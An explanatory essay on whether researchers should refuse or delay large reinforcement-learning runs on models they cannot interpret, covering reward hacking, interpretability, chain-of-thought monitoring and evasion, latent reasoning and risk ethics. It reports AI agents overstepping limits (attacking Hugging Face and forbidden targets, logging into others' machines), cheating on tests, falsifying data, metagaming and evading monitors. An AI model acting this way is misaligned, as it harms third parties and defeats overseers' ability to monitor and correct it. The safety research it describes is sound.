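# Should AI researchers refuse or delay large reinforcement-learning runs they cannot interpret?

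## What is a researcher being asked to refuse?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, build their strongest systems in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The labs can only partly explain how the resulting systems work. Some researchers inside and outside the labs have concluded that people with the skills to carry out the largest RL runs should delay them or refuse to take part. Others answer that the runs will go ahead regardless, so it is better for careful people to do them.

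The dispute intensified in 2026. In August OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned RL run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model pursues what its developers and users intend. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Much of the argument that followed fails to separate a company's decision about one run from an individual's decision about a job.

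### How labs train a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the lab has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably complete tasks.

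RL starts from that model. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program, with a set of tests that a correct repair would pass. The model writes out its reasoning as text, called the chain of thought, may open some files and run some commands, and then submits a repair. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the lab can have it try the same task, say, eight times and get different attempts.

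A program then runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. (Where no such test exists, another AI model often grades the attempts against written criteria.) Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then adjusts the parameters so that what the model wrote and did in the two passing attempts becomes slightly more likely, and what it did in the six failures slightly less likely. The process repeats with the next batch of tasks.

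In symbols, a simple version of the adjustment is

Δθ ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇θ log pθ(aᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the task, aᵢ for attempt i, rᵢ for its score and r̄ for the average score. The last factor is the direction of change in the parameters that would make attempt i more probable. Working algorithms add refinements, mostly to keep each step small. But even the simple version shows that the designers control the tasks and the rule that produces r, and that no term represents why an attempt succeeded.

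So a repair that fixes the bug earns a 1, as does a "repair" that rewrites the tests until they pass, and the algorithm reinforces both. This is reward hacking, which OpenAI defines as finding ways to receive high rewards "without actually achieving the intended outcome". The lab can add a check for tampered tests, but the algorithm will then reinforce real repairs along with any cheating that the new check misses.

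In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares developing an AI model to growing a plant. Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. The mechanisms that do the model's thinking emerge from those ingredients. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed" and that it is produced by repeating a simple optimisation step many times.

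OpenAI deliberately tries to score only the outcome of a model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking thoughts would have an incentive to hide the others. Labs also score what models do. Pachocki describes graders, usually AI models, that reward actions for agreeing with a written specification of good behaviour. He thinks this method works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers and on how the model generalises to the rest.

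The size of a run is the amount of computation it uses, which grows with the size of the model, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt. Training an agent that works for hours on a single task takes far more computation than training a chatbot that answers in a paragraph. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" run. OpenAI contrasted its "largest planned frontier RL run" with "smaller-scale training" but gave no figure for either. In this dispute, "large" seems to mean large by the lab's own past standards, and large enough that the lab expects the run to produce new abilities.

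There are two reasons to object to the run itself and not only to the release of the resulting model. First, Pachocki warns that if a lab takes a model that thinks in generally aligned ways and trains it hard enough on very difficult objectives, the model can learn to bend those aligned-seeming thoughts toward the goal. Second, a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and RL runs often give them tools. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

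### Three meanings of "cannot interpret"

People who say that labs cannot interpret their models may be making any of three complaints, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

One complaint is that nobody can say which internal computations produced a given answer. Interpretability research in the strict sense tries to identify those computations. For example, Amodei reports that when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can watch the internal feature for "Dallas" trigger the one for "Texas", after which "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". Researchers have traced only a small number of these circuits by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

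A second complaint is that researchers rely mostly on the text a model writes as it works, and this text may leave out what matters. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that omits it. A model may also do some of its reasoning in its internal numbers rather than in text. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is diminishing.

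The remaining complaint is that nobody can confidently predict what the model will do in a situation unlike those it met in training. Pachocki says that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that large runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. His example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating humans but exceeded their scope in other ways that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A much milder case comes from OpenAI's tests of a monitoring system for models that work for long periods. A model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began logging in to other machines and tried some that belonged to other employees.

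These complaints are connected, but one can be resolved without resolving the others. Amodei argues that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out because they do not understand the mechanism. But understanding a mechanism does not guarantee prediction. Physicists understand how a snowflake forms and still cannot say what shape the next one will take. A long record of tests may also support decent predictions about familiar tasks even when nobody understands the mechanism. And if a model's chain of thought is readable and honest today, it still may not let anyone predict what the same model would do next month with different tools.

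How much a refusal covers depends on what "cannot interpret" means. If it means lacking a full mechanism, the objection applies to every current frontier model, including those that have only been pretrained. If it means a lack of readability, that varies between runs and depends partly on how the lab trains, so an objector could ask the lab to train differently rather than cancel the run. If it means being unable to predict behaviour, someone has to decide which behaviours need predicting and how confidently, because prediction is a matter of degree.

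Before a run begins, the model it will produce does not exist, so researchers can interpret only its predecessors and smaller trial versions. Once training is under way, they can also examine saved copies of the partly trained model. A researcher who refuses at the start is therefore acting on a forecast that the finished model will be opaque.

### Who decides, and who contributes

Executives and the research leads who control the computing budget presumably decide whether to start a run. OpenAI has published more about how it reviews safeguards than about how it makes that decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval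 or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. These rules deal largely with deployment, but they also apply to development when a model crosses the highest capability threshold, "Critical". By November 2026 OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before outside release.

Most of the people who contribute to a run have no vote on whether it goes ahead. They write the tasks and graders, keep the computing clusters working, build the monitors and test the intermediate versions. Some of them can interrupt it, however. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An engineer who does so is following instructions rather than refusing,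 even though the training stops.

It is also hard to say which contributions count as helping with a run. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general progress in AI. For example, RL from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was key to making the early assistants. A researcher who builds a better monitor may make a run safer and also enable it to go ahead.

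### What a person can do

The mildest course is to ask managers or a safety committee for a delay. The researcher explains what evidence is missing and leaves the decision to whoever already had the authority to make it.

Refusing to take part oneself goes further, and this is conscientious objection in the proper sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines conscientious objection as refusal to conform to a rule, mandate or legal directive on grounds of personal opposition to it. The familiar example is a conscript who tells the army he will not serve and accepts arrest. In a lab, the directive is a work assignment and the likely penalty is a worse position or dismissal. Some philosophers distinguish the open objector from the conscientious evader, who dodges the draft in secret. By the same reasoning, covertly underperforming on a training run is not conscientious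 objection.

On the traditional view, a conscientious objector mainly wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing, while someone engaged in civil disobedience addresses the public and seeks reform. The encyclopedia notes doubts about how sharp this distinction is, since objectors often explain themselves openly and many refusals together can work like a protest. AI researchers who refuse to work on a run may have either purpose. Stepping aside is enough for a researcher concerned with personal integrity, even if the run finishes on schedule, but not for one who wants to change what the lab does.

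Trying to stop the run means trying to halt other people's work as well as one's own, for instance through a joint refusal or an employees' union. Resigning ends the researcher's contribution, but also the chance to object to the next run from inside. A researcher can resign quietly or use the departure to send a message, as Coxon did. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected danger or wrongdoing to people outside the normal line of management. It is different from refusing to work, since someone can report a danger and keep working, or refuse without reporting anything. Whether the law protects the researcher is a separate question for each of these acts.

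### How much the claim asks

The weak form of the claim is that a large run should wait until there is better evidence of safety, and the strong form is that nobody should carry it out at all.

Labs themselves have endorsed versions of the weak form. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated step, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" for now. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, applies the strong form to companies. It relies heavily on the signal a shutdown would send to governments and competitors.

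In the weak form, an individual researcher refuses to work on a run until the safety case exists or an outside reviewer has read it. The strong form has no such condition and can extend well beyond one run. The 2026 LessWrong post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* first advises lab employees to refuse "bad things" and see whether the company fires them. If the company as a whole is doing harm, the post advises them to refuse all work, which at Anthropic or OpenAI would mean refusing until training runs stop. One commenter thought it reasonable to decline a particular task, but considered declining to work at all to be just not doing the job. Another complained that the post never defines a bad task or gives a borderline example. That complaint seems fair, since many people contribute to a run in many different ways.

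Whether a lab should delay a run is a separate question from whether an individual researcher should refuse to work on it. Someone can think a lab should delay and still think its safety staff should keep working if it does not. Pachocki, for example, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he leads research at a company that is training frontier models. A researcher can also consistently decline the work on grounds of conscience without believing that everyone else must do the same.

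The line between weak and strong also depends on what evidence the objector wants. A lab might produce a set of documents and test results in weeks. Amodei bet that a dependable "brain scan" for models was five to ten years away. Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise without the help of more powerful AI. If a researcher insists on that theory first and will not help to build the more powerful AI, the delay they are asking for could be very hard to distinguish from a ban.

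## How much can labs see of what a large training run produces?

Labs have no theory of how models generalise, so they have to inspect what a run has produced. They can study the numbers inside the model, read the text it writes while it works, or put it in test situations and measure how often it behaves in particular ways. Much of the recent evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol.

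### Looking inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts those numbers represent. In models that process images, they found single units, or neurons, that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel. Amodei wrote in an April 2025 essay that Anthropic found a few neurons like this in language models, but a great many that responded to a mix of unrelated words. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

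One way to untangle the jumble is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It rewrites a list of activations h as a sum:

h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a pattern across many neurons, called a feature, and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the sum to match h while keeping nearly all the fⱼ at zero, so a handful of features must account for each piece of text. Researchers, or another AI model, then look at the passages that activate a feature and label it. One of Amodei's examples is "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also turn a feature up to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

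Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so those features cover perhaps 3% of them. Finding a feature can show that a model has a concept, but a lab that finds no feature for deceiving its staff has only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

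Anthropic has also tried using these tools to diagnose a fault. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas after a real RL run nobody knows whether the model has a hidden one.

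Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that a dependable brain scan for models would take five to ten years, so he may have a more modest tool in mind for 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, in which case even the modest tool might come too late. He replies that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to find.

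Others doubt that interpretability research will help much soon. The newsletter Understanding AI judged in autumn 2026 that the field had taught researchers a lot about how models work but had produced few practical techniques for supervising them. Pachocki compares the study of small mechanisms inside a model to neuroscience. He thinks researchers in both fields can learn about the parts, but that no description they could fully understand would capture the behaviour of the whole.

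Pachocki is more hopeful about training monitors that read a model's activations directly. Such a monitor could learn from examples to flag deception without anyone having traced the circuit responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company was still investigating. If the method works, it will alert labs to deception but not explain it, and they will still have to test how often the monitor fails.

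### Reading the chain of thought

For now, labs rely much more on the chain of thought, which matters for training as well as release. OpenAI says it is less certain of a model's alignment during training, so it depends more heavily then on monitoring and on sandboxing, which restricts what the model can reach.

As the model works, a monitor, usually another language model, reads its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and refers suspicious cases to people. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks that it could cheat on. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A weaker model, GPT-4o, was good enough to act as the monitor, which is useful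 because a lab has only weaker models to monitor its strongest one.

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing. First, today's models have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks because of how they are built. A model with L layers passes information through them once to produce each token (a word or word fragment), so it can do at most L steps of computation in sequence. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, which allows another L steps. Second, models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

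Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete. A harmful action that takes little thought may leave no trace in it. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose signatories came from several rival labs, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method promising but warned that it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Pachocki similarly concedes that a model may never write down a bad tendency that does not depend on written reasoning, but says monitoring can track the extra capability that comes from reasoning in text.

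The method also depends on labs leaving the reasoning alone during training, and at least one lab has failed to do this. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought (CoT) during RL, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in its paper *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

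### Measuring how readable a model is

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the task in a way that should affect the model's behaviour, such as by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can detect the influence from the model's reasoning. A process test uses problems with only a few routes to the answer and checks whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can identify a feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

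A separate measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its own chain of thought on request. For instance, researchers might ask it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Low scores are encouraging for monitoring, because a model that cannot avoid a single word in its reasoning will probably also struggle to hide a motive there.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an early 2026 study of more than 13 frontier models on over 14,000 tasks. Most models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, although the same models succeeded 38% to 69% of the time when the instruction applied to their final answer. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, but it used the word, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times. More RL made models worse at controlling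 their reasoning, by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI called this difficulty a good thing in the title of its own post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

Astra broke the pattern, following such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra and Sol were compared at the same lengths, but the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 in March is not directly comparable because it came from longer reasoning, which is harder to control. Astra's controllability rose during RL, the opposite of what the earlier study had found. In September OpenAI did not know why, though it was fairly confident that it had not been grading the reasoning to any significant degree.

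Controllability is only a proxy, since a model that can avoid a word on request may not be able to hide a plan unprompted. But OpenAI's more direct tests gave a similar result, with Astra's reasoning containing less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests.

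Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, exchanges with other AIs and tool use. Labs have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the behaviour they grade from the reasoning they leave alone. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, as the controllability scores suggest. Third, better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

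The last of these is probably the hardest to reverse, because it comes from general progress rather than a mistake in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing anything down. RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The study concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as labs scale them up.

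There is some evidence that labs could push back. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. In symbols, it raises the mutual information

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty. The quantity is large when reading the reasoning removes most of the uncertainty about what the model will do. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. It also helped with models whose reasoning was intact. These were research models, however, and reasoning that predicts an output well may still leave out the motive. A lab would need to show that the gain survives at the scale of a frontier run.

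### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its reasoning in its activations, which researchers call latent reasoning. They worry about designs that allow much more of it.

Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it writes a token. A conventional model passes information through its layers only once per token. According to Understanding AI, recurrent depth is attractive because 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while needing less memory. A model with L layers that goes through all of them k times gets up to k × L steps between tokens instead of L, so it can solve harder problems before writing anything down.

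People disagree about how far this has gone. Pachocki replied in September that the depth of computation behind each token in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is not doing vast amounts of hidden reasoning between words. His critics worry more about future models, because a lab that gains from a little looping has a reason to try more. In the 2025 talk, Korbak had already said that a move to architectures that reason in latent space was probably the most worrying threat to monitoring.

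Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the other model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. OpenAI also points to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

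Looping accounts for only part of this. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, but so does better pretraining. It is also "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. So a researcher who persuaded a lab to drop recurrent depth would remove one cause of unreadable reasoning but leave others in place.

The people who disagree about Astra agree that monitorability matters. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that several of them, including Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change. Korbak and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed along with their colleague Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, want a firmer rule. In a joint letter, the three argued that as long as labs rely on monitorability for safety, they should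 not go ahead with developments that further reduce it.

### What rewarding results can teach

RL makes all this more pressing because of the shortcuts it can teach. Labs give their strongest models very hard tasks, and on a very hard task cheating may be the only approach that often works. In a simplified version of the RL rule, the push towards a strategy s is

push(s) ∝ pₛ (rₛ − r̄)

where pₛ is how often the model tries the strategy, rₛ is its average score, and r̄ is the average over all attempts. Suppose a model tries honest repairs 95% of the time and they pass 2% of the time, while it tampers with the tests in the other 5% of attempts and passes 80% of the time. The overall average is 0.059. The push towards tampering is then 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.059), or about +0.037, and the push towards honest work is about −0.037. Honest attempts outnumber the rest nineteen to one, and training still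 moves the model towards cheating.

If a model cheated only on the tasks that taught it to cheat, labs could patch those tasks. The larger worry is that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests becomes more willing to break rules elsewhere. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that bears on this indirectly, by measuring whether training against cheating carries over to new situations.

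The testers took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string. They planted another copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that was off limits but easier to break into. At maximum reasoning effort, and without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden copy 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, but that Astra's training had penalised cheating when it came up in other tasks.

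This is decent evidence that what a model learns about shortcuts in one setting can carry over to another. It does not show that the penalties caused the improvement, since Astra and Sol differ in many other ways. To settle whether bad habits also carry over, researchers would need to teach one model a shortcut, keep everything else the same, and look for changes in unrelated behaviour.

Rewards may also encourage a model to think about whoever is giving them. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only about the task. Metagaming became slightly more common during Astra's training, though the increase varied between sets of tasks. OpenAI can only count the cases that the model puts into words.

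### Testing what the model does

The ExploitGym exercise is behavioural testing. Testers build a situation, run the model through it many times, and count how often it misbehaves. They don't need a theory of how the model works internally, but the results can depend heavily on which situation they build.

AISI also tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. In many runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside its assignment. Financial Express reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra therefore looked much safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's, although both tests measured whether a model would leave its assigned target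 when the task got hard.

The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. When they did not mention whether internet access was allowed, the system card gives a count of 60 runs out of 499, a lower rate than the press figure. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the count fell to 2 in 500. Developers can make this kind of small edit themselves, but it only helps with boundaries that somebody thought to write down.

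In its largest test, OpenAI tried to get closer to ordinary use. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. It found no cases for either model in the most severe category, in which an action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

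A count of zero gives a useful upper limit on how often an event is likely to happen, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If an event has probability p on each task, the chance of never seeing it in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below roughly 3/n. With 54,218 tasks, 3/n is about 1 in 18,000, and a rate just under that would still mean around 55 cases in every million tasks. A lab worried about one catastrophic act would need to rule out much lower rates.

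Even that calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble the test tasks, and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better record, OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check could not exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

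Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, went further after its own three-day examination. It did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it measured to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated 41% of the time at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo based its judgement on this awareness and the short testing period.

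Behavioural testing also depends partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the Codex tasks by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI and Apollo both measured suspicion the same way. This may not matter much for highly destructive acts, because OpenAI's tests indicate that these can be detected from the actions alone. It matters more when a model does poor safety research on purpose, since this can look just like an honest mistake. If models write down less of what drives them, testers will have more trouble telling a well-behaved model from one that doesn't reveal its motives.

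### Which complaint is true today?

The complaint that nobody can say which computations produced a given answer is almost entirely true. But it was equally true before the current dispute began, so it cannot by itself explain why a researcher would refuse this year's run after working on last year's.

The complaint about readability is partly true, and readability is what has changed recently. Monitors still catch much by reading the reasoning of current models, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if the next generations become less readable, as Astra did. The detailed figures come mostly from one company's models, and readability has varied a lot between labs. In the early 2026 study, controllability ranged from 0.1% for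 DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a researcher who objects to a run needs evidence about that particular model.

Labs can estimate how often a finished model will misbehave on tasks similar to those they tested, sometimes to within a fraction of a percent. They cannot make such estimates for unfamiliar situations or for models they have not yet trained.

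## Why might not understanding a system be a reason not to train it?

Few people mind using a thing they don't understand if the worst it can do is small. The case against a large RL run therefore has to combine the labs' ignorance with claims about danger, consent and delay. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The run could cause grave harm.
2. Its makers cannot rule this out.
3. The people at risk have not consented.
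4. Waiting could reduce the risk.
5. So the makers should wait.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because someone can accept the premises and still think that waiting would do more harm than it prevented. The argument also needs a claim about how much harm delay would do.

### The taxi and the opening bridge

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Sweden, makes a version of this argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi ride with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

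Häggström thinks three differences between the cases make Altman's duty of restraint stricter than the driver's. Nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model, the AI decision risks eight billion lives instead of four, and the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly anyone.

The lack of consent counts against the lab, but it is less clear that the other two differences do. The risk could be far below 1% or far above it, so not knowing the odds counts against the lab only if the lab has to prove that the risk is small. The possible harm is larger than in the taxi case, but so is the possible benefit. The taxi case is easy because five minutes is worth almost nothing, whereas a new model might do a great deal of good, as Häggström grants.

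### Could a run cause grave harm?

OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, so the harm need not be hypothetical. But the argument depends mostly on the possibility of a catastrophe, for which there is much less evidence. Häggström argues that machines could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, that this may happen soon, and that such a machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless developers manage to align it. He thinks the timing is most open to reasonable debate.

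Some people inside and outside the labs have given numerical estimates of the danger. Häggström reports that Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023. The essay *ASI existential risk* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as putting the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. These estimates are opinions, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

These estimates also cover AI development as a whole, so a researcher can't treat Amodei's range as the risk of a single run. If the total risk were 10%, spread evenly over 20 runs, each run would carry about 0.5%. The risk is probably not spread evenly, since more capable models could do more damage.

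Small risks add up, though. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

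### How sure do the makers have to be?

Taken literally, "cannot rule this out" is true of everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. He wouldn't object to releasing a model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, but a one in a million chance concerns him more. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

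There has to be a threshold, but nobody has agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI in a way that relates to actual harms.

Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) does the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and adds that this does not amount to a ban. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict the benefits of their systems when their lawyers will argue that the harms were unpredictable. This seems right, and the labs also hold most of the evidence. But no one can meet a burden of proof without knowing the standard, so an objector should say how low the risk must be and what evidence would show it.

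Two nuclear weapons tests show that gambling on incomplete knowledge can turn out well or badly. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. In 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Both teams had a much better theory of their device than AI labs have of how models generalise.

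### Recklessness and the duty to find out

A negligent person fails to take care over a risk they should have noticed, while a reckless person knows about the risk and doesn't take adequate precautions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of someone who knowingly drives with shoddy brakes. Lab leaders who discuss the chance of catastrophe in interviews can hardly say they didn't know about it, so if they are doing wrong, they are probably being reckless. But knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless, since surgeons also know the risks they take. The question is whether the labs' precautions are adequate, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

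The law sometimes requires people to find out about risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of tugboat operators, who had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom. The paper argues that companies with AI safety logs and risk assessments likewise have a duty to act on them.

This supports a duty to use the instruments that exist. A lab that ignores its monitors' alerts is like a tug without a radio. It is harder to derive a duty to delay training until someone invents a dependable interpretability tool, which is closer to what an objector wants. Delay might still be right if the possible harm is severe enough, but then the reason is the severity of the harm.

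### Consent

If everyone affected had to agree, each person would have a veto, and large engineering projects would stop. Philosophers call a broader version of this the problem of paralysis. Almost everything people do puts others at some slight risk, so an absolute right against being put at risk would forbid driving to work. Adding up benefits and harms avoids this problem but creates another, because, as *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes, utilitarian theory draws no moral distinction between risking one's own life and risking a stranger's for the same gain.

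Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to rescue the right. The first counts a risk as a violation only above some threshold. The second allows people to impose risks but requires them to pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks paralysis looks fatal to the right without an adequate account of the threshold.

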